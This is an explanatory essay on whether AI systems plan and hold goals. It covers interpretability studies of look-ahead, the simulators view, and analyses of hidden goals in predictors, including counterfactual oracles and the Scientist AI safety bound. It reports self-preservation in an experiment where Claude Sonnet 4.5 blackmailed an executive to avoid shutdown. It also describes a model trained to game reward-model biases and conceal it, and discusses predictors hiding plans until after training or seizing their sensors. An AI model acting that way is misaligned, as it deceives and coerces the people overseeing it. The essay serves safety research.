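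Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) avoided that complication by studying an agent trained without search or an explicit world model. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned only from reward, and its network repeated its internal computation several times before each move.

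The researchers trained linear probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would push a box off it. Together, these directions formed a plan of the route. The network built the plan from both ends, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and improved it when the agent had extra time before moving. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it.

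This agent has at least part of a world model and looks ahead to get boxes onto targets. "Model-free" describes only how it learned. A habitual traveller who stores one value for the bridge and another for the road cannot plan with those values, but a large network under the same kind of training can develop a planner if the task is hard enough. This supports the idea that competent agents tend to acquire models. It does not support the reverse claim, because the agent was trained with a reward for reaching an outcome from the start.

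A good move also isn't always evidence of look-ahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), researchers studied a language model that had learned a board game through reinforcement learning. They took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's choice to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The model's representation of the board at that layer evidently determines its move. But a network that linked each kind of board directly to a move, without considering what came next, would give the same result.

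### A rhyme before the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes before reaching the end of a line, although it produces only one token (a word or part of one) at a time. They gave it the opening line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Patterns for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the choice of rhyme had changed the words leading up to it. The team also injected unrelated words into 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this a limited form of Craik's idea of trying out alternatives before acting. The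 team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, though its tools may have missed some.

Later Claude models behave similarly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. At the same line break in Claude Opus 4.6, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to steer Opus, which then wrote of "a ferocious mouse". Such steering worked about half the time. The descriptions also sometimes contain invented details. The Jacobian lens gives separate evidence. Replacing a planned "fight" with "light" in a couplet about a soldier marching into the night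 changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light".

Several studies in 2026 investigated how common such planning is in models whose internals anyone can examine. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if one of its internal representations both causes it to produce a particular later word and shapes the earlier words so that word fits.

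A simple test of look-ahead uses the English indefinite article. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose correctly in more than 80 percent of the cases that required "an". Removing that model's internal patterns for "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an". In smaller models that had chosen wrongly, multiplying the same patterns by five made "an" much more likely.

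Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. When the larger Qwen-3 models were steered toward a new sound at the end of the first line, about 40 percent of their second lines ended in the new rhyme. But steering did not lead the models to choose earlier words that made that rhyme more likely. A steered model was just as likely to produce the new sound after the words of its original line as after the words it had written under steering. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom plans several words ahead.

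Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about look-ahead in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models toward new rhymes, removed the first line and the last word of each finished couplet, and asked the model to fill in the last word. If a model had prepared for the rhyme while writing a line that ended in "trick", for example, it should fill in "trick" or a similar-sounding word more often than chance, even without the first line. All the models did this to some extent. Steering also changed whether they wrote "a" or "an" before an answer.

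The two studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues removed every other cue to the rhyme, which makes slight preparation easier to detect. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, so the model was already strongly pushed toward the rhyme, whatever words the line contained.

Ma and Rui raise a further complication, the location of the plan. They copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme, for the largest models and one smaller one.

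| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B relied on information at the line break to rhyme, although probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest model of every family. Five of Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, carried most of the rhyme information to the line break.

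Activations at the last word of the first line, "fright", mostly encode the word itself. Swapping them would affect a model that improvises in the same way as one that plans, because the improvising model could write most of the second line before using "fright" to find a rhyme. A swap at the line break that changes the rhyme is better evidence that the model has chosen a sound in advance. If that swap fails in another model, it doesn't rule out planning, since the model could keep using "fright" while choosing the words in between. The evidence for planning a word or two ahead is strong. The evidence for planning a whole line is good for Claude and Gemma-3 27B but mixed for the other models.

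### Routes that a model doesn't take

At a fork in a maze, activity in a rat's place cells sweeps down one arm and then the other, including the arm the rat doesn't choose. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for something comparable in a language model choosing a route through worlds described in text. A first probe for the unchosen route got 2 percent of pairs right, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline given only the text and the model's choice.

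A second experiment used matched pairs of worlds. The model chose route A over B and C in both worlds of each pair, but B led onward in one world and C in the other. A decoder that receives only the choice and the names of the alternatives must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. Decoding from the model's activations succeeded 52.1 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance.

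Sion leaves open the possibility that the model had such a representation, since a different probe might have found one, and cites other work from 2026 that found traces of unused but correct continuations in language models. Even finding one would not have settled whether the model simulated the routes. The text described every route, so the model could have encoded the difference between the worlds without running through either route. The rats' sweeps are better evidence of simulation because they unfold in order along a path, whereas a probe reading from one point in a network gives no such sequence.

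### Planning, or predicting someone who plans

A text predictor may look ahead because people who plan ahead wrote most of its training text, an explanation that doesn't apply to the Sokoban agent. People who write couplets, for example, often choose a rhyme first, so predicting their next word accurately requires estimating which rhyme they chose. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about stories, that when a model's activations contain information about future events, that information may reflect anticipation or help with current predictions and need not be a plan.

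Suppose that, after "grab it", a predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that the poet has "rabbit" in mind and 0.4 that it is "habit". A poet aiming for "rabbit" writes "like" as the next word half the time, and one aiming for "habit" does so one time in ten. The predictor should then give "like" a probability of

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

If researchers suppress "rabbit", the probability of "like" falls to 0.1. The representation of the rhyme affects the words leading up to the rhyme, so this predictor would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, even though it has only estimated what a poet intends.

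The difference is no clearer when the predictor generates text. If it happens to pick "like", that word becomes part of its input, and the probability of "rabbit" rises to $0.30/0.34$, or 0.88. The line will probably end in "rabbit" although no part of the system preferred that ending. So interventions on the rhyme can show that look-ahead influences the output, but not whether it serves a goal.

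A better test of whether a model chooses words in order to rhyme would use a poet whose couplets rhyme only half the time. A model that only predicts the poet's text should rhyme half the time when it continues that work, while one that aims to rhyme would do so more often. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* uses about 24 million synthetic games and 132,588 championship games, which allow a similar comparison. A predictor of championship games has to anticipate good moves because the players want to win, but it should also anticipate their mistakes.

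### Whose goals they are

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a general account of models trained to predict text, which people now call the simulators view. Janus compared such a model to the laws of physics in a simulated world, which determine what happens next but have no goals. The text can include agents with goals, such as a detective who wants to solve a murder. On this view, it is a mistake to attribute the characters' goals to the model, or to expect one fixed goal behind all the characters.

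The view fits a model trained only to predict. Such a model can continue a speech for a law or a speech against it, and to predict accurately it must give each speaker the right aims. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier findings that also fit the view. A model represents an emotion the same way whether it belongs to the user, a third person in a story or the Assistant, the character a chatbot plays. The model also represents the Assistant's personality with much the same machinery it uses for other human and fictional types.

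Jan Kulveit and co-authors, drawing on active inference, replied in 2023 that this contrast between simulators and agents is weaker than it seems. In their view, language models already resemble agents that act to make their predictions come true, and mainly lack a tight feedback loop between their actions and what they then observe. They expected this loop to close as models' outputs entered later training data and as people connected models to the world. A model could then reduce its prediction errors by changing the world to match its predictions.

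They are right that the simulators view depends on how the model is trained. While a model learns from fixed text, its guesses can't alter the next word, so training doesn't reward it for influencing what comes next. This protection comes from the training setup rather than from any natural neutrality in simulators. Even where the view is correct, it is less reassuring than it may sound. If a model simulates a character who wants to rob a bank, and someone has connected its output to a bank's computers, the harm to the bank is the same whether the goal belongs to the model or the character.

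### What later training changes

Before releasing a model, companies usually train it beyond this purely predictive state, first to behave as a helpful assistant and then by rewarding it for completing tasks. Maar and colleagues found that models with instruction training rhymed more reliably than the versions without it and scored higher on most measures of planning. The training may have made the models aim at rhymes, or it may have led them to predict a more competent writer.

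Reinforcement learning on tasks should create more pressure to plan than next-word prediction does. In ordinary prediction training, as Hanna and Ameisen explain, the model receives the correct next word whatever it guessed. If it guesses "a" where the text has "an", it continues from "an". A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from "a" and find some way to finish the sentence. Like Butlin's reinforcement learners, it has to deal with the results of what it has already done.

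Training after the text-prediction stage also changes the point of view represented inside the model. Anthropic compared a finished Claude model with the version that had learned only to predict text. In one example, a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and said that the pain was gone. While reading this sentence, the finished model represented "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", whereas the predictive version represented "pain", "now" and "feels", which would help it continue the user's words. When the finished model played another character, it represented "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of its turns.

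These results are evidence against treating the Assistant as just one character among many, since its reactions now appear while others are speaking. But a model can recognise a danger without choosing its outputs for their effects.

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to a test of goals. The model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could have used for blackmail. Its activations contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional", and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns that marked the situation as a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, though in most it still refused, giving ethical reasons. In those 13 runs it treated the shutdown as real and used a threat to prevent it, which is goal-directed behaviour. It is harder to say whether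 the goal belonged to the system, because stories about threatened machines would also lead a good predictor to this plot.

Researchers have also looked inside a model for a goal they knew it had. Others had deliberately trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among its active patterns even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without this training. The model kept some representation of its objective active even when it was irrelevant to the answer, and there is no reason to expect the same of the Othello network or a river-forecasting model.

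## Whether training for accurate prediction can produce hidden goals

Training can give a model a goal by rewarding that goal, as it did for the model that kept "reward" and "bias" active while multiplying two numbers. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the unintended goals of current AI agents to their imitation of people's writing and to later training by trial and error, which rewards them for completing tasks and for giving answers that raters like. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't go through this later training, but researchers have described several ways it might still come to steer the world.

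### A forecast that causes a bank run

The forecast that made a traveller late by discouraging him was a case of performative prediction, and a forecast of a bank run is a more serious one. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes the probability of a run. If the published probability is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.10. If it is 0.5 or more, so many depositors hurry to withdraw their money that a run happens with probability 0.98. When the chance of a run is $p$, a forecast of $q$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$.

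| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

As in the traveller's case, two forecasts, 0.10 and 0.98, come true if published. The forecast of 0.98 ruins the bank, but its expected error is less than a quarter of the other's, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A company that assigned different forecasters to similar banks for a year and kept those with the smallest errors would tend to keep the ones that had caused runs, although nobody involved wanted a run. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the simpler example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts a defeat and then throws the game to make the prediction correct.

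A little calculus shows where the incentive comes from. Let $p(q)$ be the chance of a run after a forecast of $q$, and suppose that it rises smoothly instead of jumping at 0.5. As $q$ increases, the expected error changes at the rate

$$2\,(q - p(q)) + p'(q)\,(1 - 2q).$$

The term $2(q - p(q))$ pulls the forecast toward the true probability. The other term exists only because the forecast affects depositors. It pushes forecasts above 0.5 upward and forecasts below 0.5 downward, since either move makes the outcome more certain.

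When a network is trained on a fixed record, its predictions cannot influence the outcomes it is scored on. Nothing it outputs today can change whether a bank failed in 1931, so it can reduce its error only by bringing its predictions closer to what happened.

Retraining on new data is an in-between case. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 0.60 chance of a run and runs follow at 98 percent of its banks. Retraining on those records moves the forecast to 0.98. If it publishes 0.40 instead, retraining moves the forecast to 0.10. Retraining can reinforce a forecast that leads to runs, but only because the forecaster happened to start above 0.5. The process doesn't involve comparing the two outcomes and picking the more predictable one. The bias toward runs comes from selecting forecasters by how well they did in use.

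Training on a fixed record therefore doesn't reward a network for steering. But a trained network may do things that its training never rewarded, and the remaining arguments for hidden goals all depend on that possibility.

### Whether general predictors become consequentialists

Some AI safety researchers argue that a sufficiently general predictor will become a consequentialist, meaning a system that searches widely for the actions that best serve its objective and rules none out. They reason that hard prediction problems require general abilities rather than a collection of special tricks. A system with general abilities must constantly decide how to use them, such as which inputs to examine and which calculations to continue, and training shapes these decisions to reduce prediction error. If the system later becomes able to influence the people who read its answers, or to take over more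 computers, it will probably use those abilities for the same purpose. For example, a system that predicts a camera's images would be most accurate if it seized the camera and permanently covered the lens, because every image would then be dark.

This argument is about what to expect by default and is not a proof. The doubtful step is from choosing which calculations to run to choosing effects on the world. A forecaster may learn to check the river before checking the bridge, but nothing in its training has connected accuracy with changing the river.

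The main reply is based on gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments that each reduce its error on the training data. If part of the network began to distort its present predictions to make later ones easier, the distortion would increase the present error. When the training data is a fixed record, the distortion would not make later predictions any easier, so gradient descent would weaken that part of the network.

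A defender of the argument can answer that a sufficiently capable predictor would distort its answers only after training, when the distortion would no longer be corrected. Until then it would behave exactly like a harmless predictor, so gradient descent couldn't favor one over the other. But the same is true of a network that predicts well in training and afterwards crashes, or displays a picture of a paperclip whatever the question, and nobody expects training to produce those. The defender needs a reason to expect this particular departure from good prediction. The defender also has to explain how training would lead to it, since the network would presumably make mistakes while learning to distinguish training from use. Suppose it mistakes one training record in a thousand for real use, and answers 0.98 where the true chance is 0.10. That adds 0.77 to the expected error on that record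 and 0.0008 to the average. The increase is small, but every adjustment would tend to remove it.

The paperclip comparison isn't entirely fair. In the original argument, the planning ability that makes a predictor dangerous also makes it more accurate, whereas a tendency to crash doesn't improve accuracy. Gradient descent might also correct the mistakes by making the network better at recognising training instead of removing the plan. According to the reply, removing the plan is the simpler change, which seems plausible but depends on how networks learn.

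Some evidence suggests that networks have clues about whether they are in training. Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off random parts of them, and sometimes add random noise when the finished network is in use. A 2026 study on LawZero's publication list found that language models can detect both kinds of interference, and discusses whether this could let a model detect that it is in training, regardless of the data it is reading. The finding does not show that any model uses this clue to hide a plan.

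The gradient-descent reply is better supported than the argument it answers when a predictor learns gradually from a fixed record, because training would work against steering from the start. The reply is much weaker when a network already has a goal and understands its situation.

### Optimisers inside a predictor

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce a hidden goal. Training searches through possible networks for one with a low error. The network it finds may itself search through possible plans for one that scores well on an objective of its own. People now call such a network an inner optimiser. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced human beings, who plan for many other things.

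The Sokoban network shows that training can produce an internal search, but it learned from rewards, so it doesn't show that prediction training would do the same.

An inner optimiser may have an objective other than accurate prediction. If it pursued more computing power and understood that training could alter it, it would have a reason to predict accurately until training ended. A better training objective doesn't remove this problem, since the inner optimiser would do well on any objective it understood.

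Bengio and colleagues reply that a perfectly trained predictor gives the correct probability for every question, so a hidden goal could not change its answers. Real training doesn't produce a perfect predictor. If 10,000 answers out of a trillion equally weighted ones were completely wrong, the average squared error would rise by only 0.00000001, yet those 10,000 answers might be the ones that matter. Bengio and colleagues accept that a low error doesn't rule out such a dangerous pattern, but they argue that these patterns are extremely rare and that nothing in training favors them, which their safety bound is meant to show.

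They also propose that the predictor should keep no memory between questions. This would prevent any plan that depends on remembering earlier answers, but a network that worked out the same plan afresh each time wouldn't need memory.

### Honest forecasts about other agents' plans

A predictor with no goals might still steer people if its hypotheses about the world contain agents that want to influence its answers. Paul Christiano first made this argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts by considering every computer program that could have produced the data, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of those programs would describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants might work out that someone was using their world to make predictions, and then arrange events there to manipulate those predictions.

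The blog post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. In its thought experiment, a superintelligent oracle always tries honestly to predict observable outcomes. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and must either go to war or give in. For each option, it asks the oracle how likely humanity's president is to approve of the decision ten years later. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better. But the oracle also takes into account the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, so it has to consider whether it is in a simulation.

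Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to being in a simulation run by the aliens, who have arranged for the simulated president to regret going to war. In the real world the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.3. In the simulation the figures are 0.05 and 0.95. The oracle then reports

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

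for war and

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.82$$

for giving in. If the oracle is in fact in the real world, humanity surrenders because of an honest forecast that the aliens have manipulated. Removing goals from the oracle wouldn't help, since it never had any.

This argument needs a predictor that is uncertain where it is and takes very seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. No one has observed a trained predictor doing either. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If a hypothesis involving a malicious agent came to dominate, they argue, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data. A predictor that believed in a malicious agent would also expect that agent to do harm, which should make a safety check stricter.

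That works when the suspicious hypothesis implies an obvious danger. But in the aliens' simulation, the hypothesis implies that giving in is the safe choice, and a safety check that relied on the same oracle would give the same result.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design that removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. Each time the oracle answers a question, a random process may erase the answer before anyone sees it. The oracle is scored for accuracy only if the answer is erased. If people read the answer, the oracle gets the same score regardless of what happens next.

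Suppose the chance of a run is 0.10 when the forecaster publishes nothing. A forecast of 0.98 then has an expected squared error of 0.86, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.10. The forecaster can't improve its score by causing a run, because only forecasts that no depositor reads are scored.

The answers therefore describe a world in which the oracle gives no forecast, which limits their use. If the oracle predicts a 0.60 chance of a bank run in that world, the central bank may read the forecast and rescue the bank. The forecast would then be right about a situation that never arose. Depositors who are used to a daily forecast might also take a missing one as bad news, and the oracle would have to predict the panic this caused.

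The design also fails if the oracle optimizes for more than its score on the current answer. It could use the answers that people read to make later questions easier, or to persuade people to give it more computing power. Two such oracles could each use their readable answers to help the other score well. One remedy is to design every oracle to answer as if all of them were silent. The scheme also assumes that the oracle can affect the world only through its finished answers, not by interfering with the computer it runs on or by having someone read half an answer.

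A counterfactual oracle is a good solution to the specific incentive in the bank example. However, the design is for a system that already tries to maximise its score, and it makes those attempts harmless by changing how the system is scored. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences.

### Recording who said what

The central component of Fornasiere and colleagues' Scientist AI is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. They describe the wider aim as making a system as intelligent as possible while limiting its goal-directedness and ability to act. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this ideal to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone.

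The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability each statement should have given a fixed set of data and a broad starting assumption about how the world might work (the prior). Bengio and colleagues write the posterior as $P_n$ and the trained Predictor, which only approximates it, as $Q$.

The Predictor learns from "contextualised data". Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go into the data as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the data would record that a bank's chairman told a newspaper on 3 May that the bank was sound, but wouldn't record the bank's soundness as a fact.

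Suppose that 70 percent of banks in this position are sound, and that a chairman always calls a sound bank sound and calls an unsound one sound nine times in ten. A model that imitates chairmen will produce the reassuring answer with probability

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.97.$$

The Predictor should learn that if the chairman says the bank is sound, the probability that it is sound is $0.7/0.97$, or about 0.72. To learn this, it has to account for the possibility that he said so because the bank is sound. This trains it to assess claims whose truth nobody has recorded.

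This blocks the most obvious source of unintended goals, which is imitating people who have them. If a character in a story pleads not to be switched off, the data record only that an author wrote the plea. The Predictor has to explain why someone would write it, not continue it as its own speech. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate.

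So far they have specified what contextualisation must achieve but not an algorithm for doing it. They also assume that factual statements will keep their intended meaning on subjects where the data contain almost nothing but people's claims. "The bank is sound" could gradually come to mean something closer to "respectable people call the bank sound". Asked at the talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't rule it out completely, and suggested comparing the Predictor's use of language with an ordinary language model's.

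The "ELK" in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it has learned when its training never checked those reports. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor may fail to report something it has learned but won't confidently state a falsehood. He doesn't claim this solves ELK, but it may be enough for safety decisions, because people can refuse to act whenever the Predictor's answer is uncertain. However, the guarantee assumes unlimited training, and even then it covers nearly all questions rather than all of them.

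### Training without consequences

Contextualised data don't address self-fulfilling forecasts, so Bengio and colleagues also require consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers have, or the effects anyone expects or wants them to have. In the talk, Bengio ruled out both real interaction with the world during training and anticipated interaction, in which a system models how a biased answer might reduce its future errors.

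The Predictor can still learn what its answers would cause. It should be able to predict that publishing the answer 0.98 would lead to a run with probability 0.98, just as it can predict the effects of an interest-rate rise. Training rewards it for predicting these effects accurately, not for preferring one result.

The rule also forbids engineers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by comparing their errors in use, although people often choose human forecasters by their records. Engineers may add later events to the data for a new training run. By itself, this can lock in a self-fulfilling forecast, but it doesn't favour more predictable ones. The rule could be hard to follow in a competitive market, because customers would choose between rival predictors by their track records even if no engineer did.

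Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They shuffle possible futures in ways that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. If the Predictor forecasts a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the marker will go right, that becomes the actual probability. A Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to $+5$ could forecast 0.75 when the marker is left of that point and 0.25 when it is to the right.

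Left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 0.75 at $+3$ must forecast 0.25 at $-3$. It would push a marker at $-3$ away from $+5$, so it can't steer toward $+5$ from both sides. But it could steer toward zero, because that policy is its own mirror image. The paper leaves open how many such symmetries the real world contains. A run and a quiet day at the bank don't seem to be mirror images. After a forecast of 0.98 a run has probability 0.98, while after a forecast of 0.10 a quiet day has probability 0.90, so swapping the two outcomes changes the probabilities. In that case, preventing steering depends more on the ban on rewarding consequences than on the symmetry condition.

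When several forecasts would come true if published, one still has to be chosen. Bengio and colleagues use ordinary code outside the Predictor to make this choice, and the code must follow explicit rules that people can inspect. For example, it might select the forecast with the lower chance of harm, and so publish 0.10.

Sometimes every possible forecast would change the outcome enough to make itself wrong. Suppose that a forecast of 0.5 or more for a run on a bank prompts the central bank to step in, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.05, while a lower forecast leaves it at 0.90. The paper allows the code to pick the forecast closest to the probability that results from it, which here is just under 0.5. The commercial bank would then probably fail, although a slightly higher forecast would probably have saved it. Choosing between these forecasts means deciding what should happen to that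 bank, which can't be decided on grounds of accuracy.

Before the code releases an answer, a guardrail also uses the Predictor to compare the odds of a specified harm with and without that answer. If the chance of a run is 0.10 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 0.98 raises the log odds from $-2.2$ to $3.9$, and the guardrail would withhold the forecast at any sensible threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that saying so will lead to harm, and the system withholds its prediction.

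### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are consistently too low. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They count a Predictor as dangerous if, compared with never answering, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a threshold the designers choose. A threshold of 0.7 would allow the system to roughly double the odds.

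They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior. Within each band some fraction is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such fraction in any band before training, when the Predictors are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

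$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies that proportion by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof is short. At any point in training, the Predictor is in some band, and the dangerous fraction of that band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed this product. The theorem holds however large $C_{\text{bad}}$ is, so the strength of the bound depends on the sizes of the two factors.

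The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. The paper applies similar arithmetic to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm a hundred users, with a hundred critical turns in each conversation, the Predictor would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

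The estimate of $10^{-20000}$ depends on errors being independent, which Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't assume. Errors in a neural network tend to have common causes. If one network in a million failed to recognise a certain style of manipulation, that failure could produce all 10,000 errors, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be about $10^{-6}$. That fraction might still be reassuringly small, but a much smaller increase during training would make it a concern.

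The appendix has a more careful version. Imagine that a Predictor's errors form an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions, of which only $m$ matter for the harm. If arrows of the same length point in all directions equally often, the average share of squared error that falls in the harmful dimensions is $m/d$. The chance that this share reaches some higher value $v$ is at most

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

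If 100 of 10,000 dimensions are harmful, their average share of the error is 1 percent. If a Predictor is dangerous only if that share reaches 5 percent, the chance of getting one is at most $e^{-206}$, or less than one in $10^{89}$. Real errors won't point in all directions equally, and according to the appendix, the result can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

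$C_{\text{bad}}$ is harder to estimate. The rarity of dangerous Predictors among random networks is not enough to show that training will avoid them, because accurate Predictors are also astronomically rare and training finds one anyway. The argument has to be that training selects for accuracy and does not favour dangerous Predictors over equally accurate safe ones. Consequence-invariance supports this by removing any direct signal that would favour them. Danger could still correlate with something training does favour by accident, for example if dangerous Predictors happened to be easier for gradient descent to reach.

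Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithms of such corrections to grow with the number of harmful dimensions (100 in the example) rather than the total number (10,000). But if those logarithms came to 200, they would cancel nearly all of the 206, and the bound would rise to about one in 640. The argument therefore needs measurements of these quantities as well as a claim about how they grow.

The argument that general predictors become consequentialists also bears on $C_{\text{bad}}$. If planning helps a network predict, training may favour networks that plan, and some of those may pursue the wrong goals. This would indirectly lead training to concentrate on dangerous Predictors. The bound doesn't rule this out, but it does show how strong the effect would have to be.

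### What the proof leaves open

Only a few parts of the safety case are theorems, and these rest on premises that the paper supports with informal arguments.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the paper's definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, if $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits what training can do |
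| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny | Argued from geometry, but not established for any particular harm |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is modest | Argued from the lack of a direct training signal |
| Training approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| The prior and the data favour no outcome | Assumed |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

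The last assumption is easy to overlook. The guardrail judges answers one at a time, but many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and these effects added up, the probability of the disaster would rise from one in a million to about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

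The paper also has a simpler result that does not require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest. If training converges on the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the trained system becomes safe in the limit. But this result does not cover dangerous Predictors that might arise during training, and no real training run reaches the limit.

The safety case covers only harm that comes from a Predictor's own hidden goals. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, attacks through specially written questions, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that engineers build on top of a Predictor. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by what would actually happen. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hazards that the data don't indicate, or cases where simulated aliens have distorted the posterior.

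### Honesty or reliability

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the kinds of model it considers and the data, not on what the answers will cause. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), the last of whom also co-wrote the safety paper with Bengio, object to the word. They hold that an act is honest insofar as it gives someone reason to trust the person who does it to cooperate. Trust is more than reliance, since a climber relies on a rope but isn't betrayed if it snaps. They argue that only persons can deserve trust and that persons are agents, so a system designed not to be an agent can be neither honest nor dishonest. They conclude that a safety case can't rest both on preventing agency and on ensuring honesty, and that Bengio and colleagues should speak of reliability, as one would with a calculator.

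This is partly a dispute about the word "honest", which Bengio and colleagues define in a way that a calculator could satisfy. But the ordinary meaning suggests more than the design provides. A person who cared about depositors wouldn't publish a forecast of 0.98 and then point out that it was correct. Under the paper's definition, the Predictor can honestly give that number, and only the guardrail keeps it from the public.

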